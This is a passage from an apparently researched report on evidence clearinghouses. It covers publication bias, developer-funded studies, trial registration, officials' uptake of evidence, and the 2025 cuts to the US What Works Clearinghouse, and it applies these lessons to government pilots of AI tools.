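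The 70% is less certain than the other figures. The 2020 draft attributed the entire gap to publication bias, and the corrected average of 3.9 points has a standard error of 1.9, so it could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to almost eight. The 1.4 points needs no such correction, because it is an average of everything the two teams tried. Without that complete record, the economists could have suspected a bias in the journals and estimated its size, but they could not have checked their estimate.

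The record also seems to have improved people's estimates. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and nudge practitioners to guess the average effect in the government trials. The median practitioner guessed 1.95 percentage points, much closer to the actual effect than the median academic's guess of 4.0. Practitioners may simply have remembered their failures.

### Who paid for the study

Education research offers evidence of a related distortion. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared evaluations in the US What Works Clearinghouse that a programme's developer had conducted or funded with those by independent researchers. Within the same programme, the developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large, after allowing for other differences between the studies. An earlier version of the analysis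 covered roughly 170 studies in reading and maths, according to the Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*.

One innocent explanation is that developers pay to test their best products. Comparing studies of the same programme largely rules this out, and the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) reports the team's conclusion that the developers' programmes "were not simply more effective". Another is that developers train teachers better during their own trials. The larger effect would then be real, but schools buying the programme later could not count on it.

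Wolf and colleagues were not sure of the cause, but they found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing findings. A government or foundation that funds a study expects a report, but a company that commissions one can decide not to release it. Wolf suspected that a company whose trial failed would tend to call it a "pilot" and leave the results unpublished. St. Cloud State University's *The dark side of education research* reproduces this remark from the Hechinger article. Developers may also choose the test used to measure a programme's effects. A further review of 373 studies from the same clearinghouse, which EdCentral summarises, found larger effects where people with a stake in the programme had written the test.

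These studies had met the clearinghouse's standards, so rating studies by their design had not removed the problem. As a crude discount, a buyer could divide a supplier's figure of six minutes by 1.7 to get about three and a half, but that ratio comes from reading and maths programmes, and nobody knows the right one for software.

### What clearinghouses check

Clearinghouses could make it harder to hide results by asking how open each study was. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues reviewed the manuals and websites, as of October 2020, of ten clearinghouses funded by the US federal government in education, health, justice and labour, and asked staff for any missing information. Seven considered at least one open-science practice somewhere in their work. None considered whether researchers had registered an analysis plan or shared their data, code or materials.

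Even the seven did little. Only two considered registration. One, which covers home visits to families with young children, printed a trial's registration number if it had one. The other, the Prevention Services Clearinghouse, gave registered studies priority only when a service had more than 15 eligible studies. Three dealt with evaluators' conflicts of interest. The What Works Clearinghouse disclosed whether a developer had been involved, but this did not affect its rating.

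Repeating a study was the only open practice that counted towards calling a programme evidence-based, and several clearinghouses asked for two studies with significant gains. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues object that counting successes can mislead and encourages researchers to report selectively. The example above of the supplier with 20 trials shows how this can happen. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues would rather have reviewers pool every study of a programme, including those that found no effect. That is the right approach as long as reviewers can find those studies.

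Their main proposal is to announce a date after which a new study must be registered in advance to be eligible for review. Older studies would remain eligible. Medical journals did much the same in 2004, when they gave researchers a year's notice that they would publish only registered trials. Registrations rose sharply shortly before the deadline. A clearinghouse cannot order anyone to register a study, but developers who want a good rating would have a reason to register.

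### Registering studies and reporting the results

Prospective registration means recording a study's design, planned main outcome and expected end date in a public database before anyone knows the results. Anyone can then see whether the results are overdue or whether the article presents a different main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin's review of 55 large heart trials suggests how much difference it makes to declare a main outcome in advance. The trials tested drugs and supplements and were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had been registered in advance, and two (8%) reported such a benefit. In 12 of those 25, some other heart-related measure improved significantly, so almost half of the later trials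 could have been reported as successes if no main outcome had been declared.

The education clearinghouse would not accept a before-and-after comparison like this as evidence about a reading scheme. Other things changed around 2000, and newer drugs may have had less room to improve on existing care. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had used tougher comparisons or had less industry money, and neither explained the drop. The antidepressant trials also suggest that registration helped. All the negative trials that stayed unpublished had finished before 2004, when pressure to register was only starting to build. All 25 trials that finished later were published, including nine negative ones.

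Registering a trial does not guarantee that its results will be reported, so in 2007 Congress made reporting compulsory. Sponsors of many trials of medical products must now post summary results on the US government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* gives the maximum fine as $14,724 per study per day, which in principle could come to more than $5 million for a trial one year late.

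The FDA (2026) estimated in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the registry. It had just asked more than 2,200 companies and researchers to comply voluntarily. Such requests may not achieve much. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign group's attempt to shame 39 sponsors with poor records, whose compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months. The group blames limited enforcement.

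*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* argues that reporting trial results is an ethical duty regardless of what the law requires, because patients may come to distrust medical research if only the positive results appear. George Tidmarsh, writing as head of the FDA's drug centre, reports in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies are generally better at posting results than academic medical centres, and he credits their dedicated compliance staff. Many results may therefore be missing because nobody had the job of posting them.

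So a legal duty with weak enforcement gets results for about 70% of the trials it covers. That is disappointing for a law with fines attached, but far better than the result in the social science programme, where reporting was up to the researchers and 20% of null results reached print. The two figures come from very different fields, so the comparison is weak.

### Government AI pilots

A public body that wants evidence on an AI tool today will often start with the supplier's case study. Suppose a tool really saves two minutes, 30 customers each pilot it with ten officers, and the supplier writes up the best result. On average, that case study will show a saving of about 13 minutes. This can happen even if everyone measures well and reports honestly, and the customer in the case study will probably believe the figure too.

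The same choice affects results from public bodies that build their own tools, though to a lesser degree. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the team behind the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, reports that the share of accurate answers rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Publishing the weak first score as well as the better one is good practice, and so is counting an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance. But the team chose what to measure and when to publish, and it would have had less reason to write the post if accuracy had stayed at 76%.

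Other evaluations exist but stay inside government. In June 2026 the ICO, Britain's information regulator, decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could refuse a request for information about the evaluation of AI tools piloted on asylum applications. The ICO accepted that the material concerned the making of government policy and that somebody had provided information in confidence. In Scotland, the government's *AI performance evaluation and system impact* (2025) records that somebody had to use freedom of information law to ask for the accuracy rates of two AI systems at the social security agency and the staff time they saved.

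The two grounds in the Home Office case call for different remedies. Confidentiality is partly a matter of contract, and an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. It could agree to protect the supplier's prices and technical details but keep the right to publish what its own staff measured, such as minutes saved, errors found and the number of people who stopped using the tool. Some suppliers might charge more or refuse, which would be useful to know. The policy exemption belongs to the government, so no contract will remove it. Ministers would instead have to commit to publishing the results before a pilot began, when nobody knew whether they would be awkward.

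Some results are missing because no trial took place. The British government announced an agreement with OpenAI in 2025, and UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported in March that the technology department had run no trials under it. The department disclosed this in response to another freedom of information request, this one from a consultancy. Before that, outsiders could not have known whether the trials had failed, were still going on or had never started. If each pilot had needed a public entry before it began, the absence of entries would have shown that none had started, without anyone having to file a request.

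Results can also go missing when pilots close. The same department closed pilots this spring and disclosed the closures in a minister's letter updating a parliamentary committee on its digital reforms, according to Global Government Forum. Other departments and councils presumably close pilots too, often without a committee monitoring them. The FDA can report that 29.6% of trials are missing their results because it has a list of the trials, but Britain has no such list of government AI pilots.

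Registration does not forbid changes, although teams that run pilots may object that it suits a drug, which stays the same throughout a trial, better than software that they adjust every week. Government Digital Service describes the government's own approach as "test-and-learn", which means trying things quickly and changing course. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues would accept departures from a plan if researchers describe them adequately, and a probation service could log a new model version or main measure on the day it made the switch. The entry might be a page long. If the academic medical centres are any guide, the harder part is making sure that somebody at the agency still has the job of filling in the result after the pilot ends and the team moves on.

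## Whether officials use clearinghouses

Even sound ratings and a complete set of results change nothing until an official acts on them. Uptake means that officials find the evidence, consult it, understand it and change a decision because of it. Linos, who with DellaVigna compared the two sets of nudge trials, argues that getting evidence into policy is a problem of human behaviour, and that the first barrier is whether people in politics know about the evidence and value it. Researchers have mostly studied these stages separately, with different officials and different kinds of evidence, so nobody has followed one clearinghouse's findings from the website to a changed decision.

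### Finding and consulting the evidence

The fullest figures on awareness date from 2010 and come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of school districts about the What Works Clearinghouse, which was then eight years old and had a five-year contract worth $50 million. GAO's *Department of Education* (2010) estimates that 42% of districts had heard of the clearinghouse, 34% had visited its website at least once, and 11% visited seven or more times a year. Of the districts that had visited, 72% used it to a small or moderate extent when choosing teaching practices, and 18% used it to a large or very large extent. That 18% is about 6% of all districts.

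Almost three-quarters of the sampled districts replied, which is good for a survey of this kind. But the officials were describing their own habits and probably overstated how often they looked at research. For example, 97% of districts claimed to use academic journals to identify effective practices.

Teachers and school administrators knew even less. GAO staff handed out questionnaires at four education conferences, where attendees would be expected to be better informed than most of their profession. Of 391 teachers, 341 had never heard of the website and 18 had used it. Of 208 principals and other administrators, 135 had never heard of it and 32 had used it.

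How much this matters depends on who chooses the programmes, because a teacher does not need to know where a recommendation came from if someone at the state agency has read the report. State officials were much better informed. Of the 38 agencies that replied, 33 knew of the clearinghouse and had visited its site, 19 of them at least seven times a year. Only six of the 33 used it to a large extent in their decisions. States and districts were less likely to use it to advise schools that had missed their academic targets than to inform choices about curriculum or teacher training.

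GAO also asked what would make people use the clearinghouse more. About two-thirds of the districts that had visited wanted reviews of programmes they were already using or considering. Half wanted more timely reviews, and slightly fewer wanted a website that was easier to use. These answers suggest that officials come with a particular product in mind and leave when they can't find it. Two-thirds also said they would use the site more if it had more reports showing positive effects, but reviewers can't supply those on request without relaxing their standards.

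The department responded with more publicity. According to GAO, the department updated its outreach plan, approached the main education associations, and began to track visits to its product pages and referrals from other websites. These counts are easy to collect but are weak evidence of uptake, since a visitor might be a superintendent about to sign a contract or a student writing an essay. The department also collected feedback from people who already used the site, but GAO pointed out that this excluded people who did not.

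For a January 2024 report on efforts to improve the weakest schools, GAO interviewed seven school leaders, and none of them knew that the clearinghouse existed. Two said they often chose programmes by asking colleagues or posting in informal social media groups. One school official and two district officials turned to consultants or to companies that sell educational products. GAO stresses that seven interviews cannot establish a national rate, and in its 2019 survey officials in 30 states had described the clearinghouse as moderately or very helpful. The pattern is still much like that of 2010, with knowledge of the clearinghouse concentrated in state offices. The reliance on vendors is a worry because developers use clearinghouse grades in their marketing, as the section on ratings mentioned, so some of these schools may have seen the findings only as a salesperson chose to present them.

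More recent figures cover research in general. *School Leaders Are Confident in Using Education Research* (Holquist, 2025) reports a federal survey from January 2025 in which 81% of public school leaders felt mostly or very confident about applying research evidence. Only 34% said they often or always used journal articles or empirical studies when writing or revising programmes and policies. The question did not mention clearinghouses, so some of the other 66% may have been reading clearinghouse summaries instead of articles. Still, the gap suggests that training heads to feel comfortable with research would not be enough to make them use it.

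### Sending the evidence out

A clearinghouse can send its findings to officials who do not visit its website. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, tested this approach in two trials, known as the Literacy Octopus, that covered about 13,000 primary schools. Different groups of schools received different materials on teaching reading and writing to children aged seven to eleven.

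In the larger trial, the organisers simply sent resources to schools. Some schools received a printed booklet on improving reading. Others got a research magazine, a regular email digest and access to Evidence 4 Impact, a searchable database. This group comes closest to a test of a clearinghouse. The remaining groups got a link to a recorded webinar or access to a website of visual guides for teachers. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, pupils' English scores were no better in any of these groups than in the schools that received nothing.

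In the other trial, schools received similar materials, and some also got invitations to a seminar, a Saturday conference or after-school training sessions. One version of the training included diagnostic tests for pupils and had teachers observe one another's lessons. Scores again did not improve. Teachers also did not report using research more on any of six measures, but this finding is much weaker than the one about scores because so few teachers returned the questionnaires.

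The evaluators' summary, *Evidence-based Literacy Support* (Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues, 2017), partly explains the result. Six in ten schools engaged little or not at all, citing lack of time and a preference for more interactive support. If the materials had raised scores by 0.05 standard deviations in the other four in ten, the average across all schools would have risen by only 0.02, which even a large trial could miss. So the trials cannot rule out a small benefit for schools that engaged, but they do show that mailing materials to schools does not produce a worthwhile benefit across a school system. The foundation drew that conclusion and moved to more intensive support, including a network of schools that help others apply research.

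An experiment in Brazil had a more encouraging result. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) worked with a national association of municipalities at its convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. An experienced local presenter told them that reminder letters had increased tax payment in several trials. She showed a sample letter, listed the features that seemed to work (the due date, the possibility of a fine, and a line saying that most people pay on time) and gave out a short printed brief. Surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders.

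About 38% of the invited mayors attended the 45-minute talk. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 32% of municipalities in the control group that used them. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the plausible range is from zero to about 21 points. Because the estimate applies only to mayors who attended, inviting 100 mayors led around four additional municipalities to send reminders, which is a decent effect for a short talk.

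The Brazilian project told mayors about one action and gave them a template for it. The English project sent schools general advice on literacy, and although all of it included suggestions for use, each teacher had to work out what to change. Brazilian mayors also have the legal power to order a reminder letter and a direct interest in tax revenue, whereas a booklet sent to a school may reach someone who cannot alter the timetable. Hjort and colleagues chose the reminder letter because it is cheap and politically harmless, and they warn that a costly or contentious policy might not spread in the same way.

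The Brazilian and English studies also measured success at different points. The Brazilian surveyors asked whether a municipality had adopted the policy. The English trials could show an effect only if teachers read the material, changed their lessons, and changed them well enough to raise test scores a year later. A clearinghouse with the same readers might therefore succeed on the Brazilian measure and fail on the English one.

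In the Brazilian experiment, the researchers later emailed a link to the brief to the invited mayors who had missed the session. Relatively few clicked on it, which makes the two results look less contradictory. Unlike the session, the email came without a person to answer questions or a host that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues also cannot tell how much of the effect came from the evidence. Some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation from the same host without the evidence might have worked as well.

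Most AI purchases resemble the reading scheme more than the tax letter. The head of a probation service who reads that note-writing software saved time elsewhere still has to find a budget, check that the software works with the service's records system and retrain staff. Emailing every agency a list of good results would probably have about as much effect as the Octopus did.

### Understanding what the evidence implies

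Even officials who read the evidence may give it too little weight. Toma and Bell tested this with 191 federal employees from 22 US agencies, all of whom worked with evidence or made funding decisions. The employees read descriptions of hypothetical government programmes and stated the most their department should pay for each one. The descriptions varied at random in how many people the programme reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only an intermediate one.

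Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, combined features such as the number of people helped and how long the effects lasted into a single measure, person-years of impact, and calculated how the officials' valuations changed with it. An elasticity of 1 would mean that they valued a programme with 10% more impact 10% more. Their elasticity was 0.33, which implies that they would value a programme with ten times the impact only about 2.1 times as much. They were more sensitive to how long the effects lasted (0.58) than to the number of people helped (0.24). A sample of 500 members of the public was less sensitive than the officials, with an overall elasticity of 0.21.

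Two simple aids made officials more responsive to a programme's impact. When officials saw two similar programmes side by side on one screen, the elasticity rose by 0.26, to 0.59. At that level, a programme with ten times the impact of another would look about four times as valuable. The elasticity rose by 0.20 when the screen showed an annual cost per person helped. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, an official summary of the experiment, suggests that agencies should also make their funding decisions together, on one day, so that officials can compare programmes.

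Officials might have good reasons for a weak response, because launching any programme may bring political benefits that do not depend on how many people it reaches. Toma and Bell reply that the aids added no information, so if they changed the valuations, the sums must have been difficult. This is persuasive for the cost figure but less so for the side-by-side display, which may also have hinted that the researchers cared about the difference between the programmes. Only 13% of the employees the team contacted took part, and they were probably the ones who like evidence, so the real figure for federal officials could be lower than 0.33.

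A clearinghouse can easily help buyers compare tools by listing them side by side with their cost per hour saved. Suppose one note-writing tool costs £150 per officer per year and saves two minutes a meeting, and another costs £270 and saves six. An officer with 20 meetings a week for 45 weeks has 900 meetings a year, so the tools save 30 and 90 hours, at £5 and £3 per hour saved. If each tool had its own page with an evidence tier and an effect size, the buyer would have to do that calculation. A side-by-side listing would show immediately that the more expensive tool is better value.

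Officials also have difficulty judging how far to trust a study. Hjort and colleagues ran another experiment in Brazil with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors. The officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town, had the chance to buy the result of a real study with lottery tickets, and then guessed again. They paid the equivalent of about $36 on average, so they valued the information. Most moved their guesses towards the study's result, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

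Officials gave larger studies more weight, but not enough. If a study's precision depends only on its size, one with eleven times as many children should get eleven times the weight, relative to the official's prior beliefs. A study from Colombia was about eleven times the size of one from Jamaica, and the officials gave it 1.8 times the weight. A national American study was 38 times the size of one from Michigan, and they gave it 5.4 times the weight. Hjort and colleagues cannot tell whether the officials trusted the big studies too little or the small ones too much. Either mistake would be serious with government AI, where many pilots are tiny and, as the last section showed, the published results of small pilots are the most exaggerated.

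Evidence that a policy doesn't work raises a further difficulty. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) studied a small cash incentive that several American states already offered to families who open a college savings account. With the Illinois treasurer's office, they emailed 734,070 residents and found that the incentive did not increase sign-ups. They then asked state officials who run such accounts to forecast the result, with a reward for accuracy, and told about half of them, chosen at random, the actual result.

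The officials had been too optimistic. Those who saw the result revised their beliefs and became less keen to expand the incentive, which is the kind of response a clearinghouse is meant to produce. It is less clear how the result affected their interest in further experiments. The paper's introduction describes more interest in paying for new evaluations in place of business as usual, while its abstract reports that demand for experiments fell. Briscese and List lean towards the view that one disappointing trial made officials less interested in trials in general. A representative sample of Americans, by contrast, still supported experiments after hearing about the failed trial, but they thought less of the competence and integrity of the office that had run it. Explaining why unexpected results are useful partly restored their opinion of the office.

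Briscese and List (2026) have since proposed a follow-up study, under the same title, that treats the question as open. They plan to show state officials a well-known trial of workplace pension letters that found no effect, and to tell some of them why the trial is reliable. If officials turn against experiments only because they distrust the particular study, that information should help. The officials will also divide lottery tickets between a free evaluation by University of Chicago researchers and a $1,000 gift to charity, which tests their demand for evidence better than a survey question would. The planned sample is only 100 to 300 people, so the study could miss a small effect. An AI clearinghouse would have to publish many failures, and the results would help its staff predict whether readers will treat those failures as useful warnings or as a reason to stop testing.

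### From evidence to a changed decision

Officials often fail to act on a result even when they know it, understand it and accept it. The best evidence on this comes from the nudge trials that the Behavioural Insights Team's North American arm ran with American cities. The previous section used these trials to measure publication bias. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024) went back to the cities to ask what had happened after the trials.

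The researchers followed up on 73 randomised trials run with 67 departments in 30 cities from 2015 to 2019. A typical trial compared a city's standard letter about an unpaid fine with a simpler version, or tested a new reminder against no reminder. Starting in March 2021, the researchers contacted every department, asked whether it still sent the message and requested a copy. They got an answer for all 73 trials after a year and about four exchanges per department. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used any of the tested versions after the trial ended.

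Cities adopted 27% of the tested messages (20 out of 73), a low rate given the favourable conditions. The city had helped to design each message, its lawyers had already cleared the wording, and the evidence came from its own residents. Staff from the nudge team had also presented the results in person and left a short report in plain language. Forgetting does not explain the low rate, since 14 of the 15 staff who mentioned the results years later remembered them correctly. An official using a clearinghouse would be acting on somebody else's trial, with none of these advantages.

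| Trials grouped by | Lower adoption rate | Higher adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical result | 25%: negative, or positive but not significant | 30%: positive and significant |
| Size of effect | 17%: smallest third | 38%: largest third |
| City's population | 22%: smaller cities | 32%: larger cities |
| City staff member who worked on the trial | 19%: had left | 33%: still there |
| Type of message | 12%: new message | 67%: change to an existing one |

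The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted ten of the 33 trials with a positive and significant result. Before the findings came out, 118 researchers, nudge specialists, government workers and others forecast that evidence would matter far more than it did.

Evidence may still have some influence. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest. But each third contains only about 24 trials, so the standard error of that 21-point gap is roughly 12 or 13 points, and the true gap might be zero or more than 40 points. Evidence also seems to have helped cities choose between versions. In six trials with several versions, the city kept one, and in five of those it was the version that had worked best.

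The type of message made by far the largest difference to whether cities kept a change. They kept it in 14 of 21 cases when the trial modified a letter they already sent, and in six of 52 when it introduced a new message. The forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, and it was 55. Cities dropped two of the new messages even though these had raised the desired behaviour by more than 20 percentage points.

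DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia, the tendency to keep doing what existing routines provide for. An agency that already sends a letter has a person, a budget and a date for sending it, and only needs to change the text. An agency that sends no letter must decide to send one and find someone to do it every month. The data fit this account well, since the cities that failed to adopt a new message were sending nothing at all, rather than a message with different wording.

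Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The gap was just as large for emails, which cost almost nothing, so saving on postage probably doesn't explain why cities dropped the new messages. The gap also persisted between trials within the same city, which makes it less likely that departments with existing letters were simply better run. DellaVigna and colleagues concede that officials may have had more faith from the start in changes to existing letters. They also found in the Brazilian data that the mayors' session had a larger persuasive effect in places that already sent taxpayers some kind of reminder, although another statistical model can explain that result too.

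They then asked staff in cities that had dropped a successful nudge, and city officials who had taken no part in the trials, what would have helped. Both groups ranked having leaders make it a priority near the top of seven options, above money, staffing, training and logistical help. Stronger evidence and simple reminders came last. This weakens the case that better ratings would improve decisions. People may misjudge what would have changed their minds, but these answers are consistent with the adoption rates.

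If the cities had kept every nudge that worked, the average trial would have improved its target by 2.7 percentage points. Because of inertia, the gain was only about 0.9 points, a third of that. Almost all of the lost improvement was from new messages.

An AI clearinghouse would presumably have the most influence on agencies that already use a similar tool, for instance when a contract for dictation software is up for renewal, and the least on agencies that have never bought one. That gap might be smaller or larger for AI than it was for the cities' letters, because letters cost very little, whereas software comes with a licence fee and a sales team. Inertia could also keep a poor tool in service, because an agency that has built its case notes around one product will find reasons to keep it after a bad result, much as states kept offering savings incentives that nobody had tested.

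### Tying money to ratings

If officials do not use evidence voluntarily, a government can make funding depend on it. In the United States, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires the weakest schools to have improvement plans that include evidence-based interventions. These schools are at least the bottom 5% of those that receive federal money for poor pupils, along with high schools where a third or more of pupils fail to graduate. If a school pays for an intervention with its federal improvement grant, the intervention must have evidence from one of the Act's top three tiers.

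GAO's 2024 report examined a nationally representative sample of these plans. It estimates that 58% (48% to 68%, given the sample size) included at least one programme for which the What Works Clearinghouse had reviewed a good study with favourable results. An estimated 18% (11% to 27%) included a programme that good studies had shown to be ineffective. A school may well appear in both groups, since plans often list several programmes.

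GAO had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the 58% is due to the rule. Some widely sold programmes have good evidence behind them, and schools would have bought those anyway. None of the seven school leaders GAO interviewed had heard of the clearinghouse, so at least some schools were choosing its approved programmes without knowing that they were approved. The rule also doesn't require use of the clearinghouse. The department told GAO that the clearinghouse cannot determine whether a programme meets the legal definition and that there is no complete list of programmes that do.

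Signs of box-ticking are easier to find. About 14% of plans named no specific programme, only phrases such as "data-based decision making" or "structuring out-of-school time". The second phrase opens the title of one of the clearinghouse's guides, so somebody may have copied the heading. GAO did not count information clearinghouses or software for tracking grades as interventions, which suggests that some schools had listed them. One school planned to use a reading programme in kindergarten that had evidence only for older children. In another part of the plans, where schools had to identify "resource inequities", one school official looked the term up on the internet to finish the form.

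Some schools took the exercise seriously. An urban school with pupils from many ethnic backgrounds chose a programme to keep children engaged in class, cited research from similar schools, and explained how it would coach its teachers and monitor the results. The rule prompted that school to write down its reasoning, but schools that did not know where to look for research only had another section of a form to fill in.

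Enforcement was light. The department told GAO that checking schools was mainly the states' job. Barone (2024), in *GAO Report on ESSA implementation*, a commentary for the advocacy group Education Reform Now, adds that federal oversight samples only a few states and districts, although more than 5,000 schools are supposed to have such plans. He thinks federal rules work well for requirements that anyone can check, such as holding a state test, and badly for something as complicated as whether thousands of schools have chosen programmes with good evidence. That seems right, and stricter inspection would only partly solve the problem, because inspectors would need to know the research as well as the schools were supposed to know it.

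Other mandates avoid this by tying the money to a published decision, such as the Prevention Services Clearinghouse's ratings of family services or NICE's appraisals of drugs. A child welfare manager or hospital pharmacist working under these rules does not need to find, read or understand the trials, because the rating body does that once for everyone. They learn of the decisions because the money depends on them.

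That is a much stronger way to influence officials than the schools' rule, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly. It also makes every weakness in the ratings more harmful. Suppliers would have far more reason to hide failed trials, and a tool that narrowly missed a threshold would lose its funding as well as its grade. Agencies could buy only what the reviewers had already examined, which would favour suppliers whose tools were reviewed first. After two decades, the What Works Clearinghouse had still not reviewed every study that met its standards, partly because it lacked the resources.

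## Slow reviews, high costs and closures

The What Works Clearinghouse fell behind partly because reviewing studies is slow, skilled work that needs funding every year. US government agencies stopped funding a major clearinghouse in 2018 and again in 2025.

### Staff and money

Having a second trained rater review every study catches mistakes but doubles the work, and someone has to settle the disagreements. Staff also have to repeat their literature searches by hand to keep the site current. Buckley and colleagues call the process laborious and expensive, and they think this is why clearinghouses update on such different schedules.

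If two raters each spend three days on a study and a senior colleague spends one day reconciling their answers, a clearinghouse that reviews 200 studies a year would need 1,400 working days, or six to seven full-time people. That excludes the time spent searching for studies and writing summaries. After five years it would have 1,000 studies on file. Keeping these reviews current by rechecking each study every two years, at two days per study, would take another 1,000 days a year, or four to five more people.

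Few clearinghouses publish their costs. The best figure for the What Works Clearinghouse is still the five-year, $50 million contract in GAO's 2010 report. That is $10 million a year, or about one dollar in every 8,000 of the Education Department's recent $80 billion budget.

Helping researchers produce studies worth reviewing costs extra. In January 2025 the Institute of Education Sciences, the department's research arm and the clearinghouse's parent, awarded a research contractor, Abt Associates, $23.3 million to do this. According to the institute's *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)*, Abt would advise the outside evaluators of projects that the department funded, so that their evaluations met the clearinghouse's standards. This is sensible spending, because correcting a trial's design before it starts is much cheaper than rejecting the trial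 three years later.

Contractors such as Abt do much of the institute's work. In The EduLedger's *Federal education research agency has lost touch with classrooms, internal report warns*, Frank Fernandez, who studies education policy at the University of Wisconsin, complains that the institute is given a mandate without the staff to carry it out, encouraged to hire contractors, and then criticized for hiring them. A government can also cancel contracts overnight, as became obvious in 2025.

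### Two closures

NREPP, a federal registry of programmes to prevent or treat substance abuse and mental illness, closed first. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, the part of the US health department that funded and ran the registry, suspended it in 2018. Buckley and colleagues attribute the suspension mainly to concerns about the registry's methods and a change in the department's priorities.

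If NREPP's ratings were unreliable, the agency could have tightened its rules, as the education clearinghouse did when it stopped letting its topic teams adjust the standards, and rated the programmes again. But better ratings would not have kept NREPP open if officials wanted to spend the money on something else. One agency controlled both the budget and the website, so it could stop the work with one decision.

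The What Works Clearinghouse had a better reputation, but that did not protect it either. On 10 February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, announced the end of 89 Education Department contracts worth $881 million. *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (Sparks and Klein, 2025) reports that the clearinghouse's contracts were among them. Abt's contract began on 15 January and ended on the day of the announcement, before the firm had helped any evaluators. The government presumably paid only a small part of the $23.3 million award.

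Grover Whitehurst, the institute's first director, told Sparks and Klein that the cuts made no sense as a way to make it leaner and more effective. They would make sense to someone who wanted to cut whatever carried the least legal risk. Congress requires the institute to run regional research laboratories, for example, but no law mentions the clearinghouse by name. Mark Schneider, who directed the institute until 2024, welcomed the cancellations as an overdue cleanup, though his complaints were mostly about old surveys and contracting procedures.

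A legal mandate did not always protect work from being cut, but it gave officials a reason to restore some of it. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on 1 December 2026, counted 108 terminated contracts, some of them for studies that the law requires. The department told GAO that it had not consulted the institute's acting director. The institute then had to work out which contracts to reinstate or replace, and legal deadlines were one of its criteria. Youth Today's *Education department reinstates some research and data activities* (2025) lists regional laboratories for which the department intended to seek new bids. For the clearinghouse, the department restored only the contract that keeps the website running, and Governing reported that it did not plan to reinstate any of the contracts for new content.

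The Institute of Education Sciences' *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026) reported in February that the What Works Clearinghouse had still completed 271 study reviews since October, but not how many of those studies met its standards. The institute also changed the protocol to save time. The clearinghouse can now use a simplified process with only one reviewer to re-review studies it rated under older standards. It does not re-review studies rated under the previous protocol unless the team's leaders justify doing so and the institute approves. Both rules save money, but the first also loses some of the checking that a second reviewer provides.

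In May 2026 the What Works Clearinghouse still offered its practice guides, reports on particular programmes and reviews of single studies online. The guides, which give teachers recommendations on topics such as helping struggling readers, were also still being used to develop other materials. In February the Institute of Education Sciences' *New Toolkit Supports Educators in Implementing the Assisting Students Struggling with Mathematics* (2026) announced training materials based on one of them.

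The clearinghouse has survived, but its parent institute is much weaker. The institute lost 170 of its 192 staff in the year to January 2026. The department had decided that 20 people could meet its legal duties, and GAO found no analysis to support that number. The institute began to rebuild in September 2025, and at least seven of its first nine hires were people it had laid off. A year later, two people were filling five of its six leadership posts, and the centre that oversees the clearinghouse had had no commissioner since July 2025. The institute has no strategy or workforce plan, so it is hard to predict what the clearinghouse will be doing in a year.

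Congress did not cause this shortage, since it kept the institute's budget roughly level in February 2026. But Sawchuk and Lieberman (2026), in *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding*, found that the White House budget office was still holding back more than $450 million of that year's money in August, although it normally releases such funds within six weeks. The department had also failed to spend 76% of the institute's 2025 budget for research, development and dissemination by the end of June. A legislature can fund a clearinghouse every year and still see the work stop if officials don't release the money or sign the contracts.

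Buckley and colleagues recommend that clearinghouses find several sources of funding, so that one change of government cannot close them. This is good advice for AI, because the government would often both fund the clearinghouse and own the pilots under review. A minister who controlled the clearinghouse's contract could respond to an embarrassing grade by letting the contract lapse instead of disputing the grade.

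### The argument for a smaller clearinghouse

The department had asked Amber Northern, a researcher at the conservative-leaning Thomas B. Fordham Institute, to advise on what should come next. She and her team consulted nearly 400 people, and in February 2026 the Institute of Education Sciences published the result, *Reimagining the Institute of Education Sciences*.

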